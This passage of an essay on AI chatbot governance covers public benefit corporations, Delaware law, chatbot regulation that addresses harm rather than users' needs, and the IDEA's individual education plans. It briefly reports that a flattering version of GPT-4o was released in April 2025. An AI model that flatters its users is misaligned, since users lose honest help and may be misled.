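A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic has this form, and OpenAI's business adopted it in October 2025. This form gives directors legal protection if they turn down revenue for the sake of users. But the directors decide how to balance these interests, and under Delaware law only shareholders, generally those who hold at least 2% of the shares, can sue them over it, so users such as the student cannot.

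Control by a nonprofit with a mission to benefit humanity did not stop OpenAI from releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. Under the company's new structure, directors must consider only that mission when they decide on safety and security. This duty is stronger than ordinary balancing, but a student's failure to learn recursion would probably not count as a safety issue. Corporate form also has no obvious effect on products. Elon Musk's xAI gave up public benefit status in 2024, yet its Grok 4.6 was slightly better than both Claude models at avoiding psychological harm on ImpactBench. This comparison covers too few companies to settle the matter, but corporate form seems to permit good decisions more than it causes them.

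### Rules about harm and rules about needs

Human and Watkins complained in 2022 that regulations left needs out. California's statutes now contain the word "needs", but only in the definition of the chatbots they cover. The law covers a chatbot because it can meet social needs, but doesn't require the company to find out whether it does. The company could escape the law by making its chatbot worse at sustaining a relationship. The European ban refers to distorted decisions and significant harm, the FTC's powers concern deception and unfairness, and Delaware's statute refers to public benefit. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) found that most American proposals that year focused on transparency, safety protocols and young people.

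Doyal and Gough define needs by the serious harm that people suffer without them, so rules against serious harm still protect some needs. But a product that neither harms nor helps people complies with such rules. A needs-blind assistant can therefore obey all of these laws without ever helping the student learn.

The Individuals with Disabilities Education Act requires American public schools to provide disabled children with special education designed "to meet their unique needs". For each child, the school and parents write a programme that records the child's present level of achievement, sets measurable annual goals and explains how the school will measure progress. The child's need is therefore part of the input, the objective and the evaluation. This work is expensive. Parents and schools also often disagree about what a child needs, so the law lets parents challenge the school's decision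 at a hearing.
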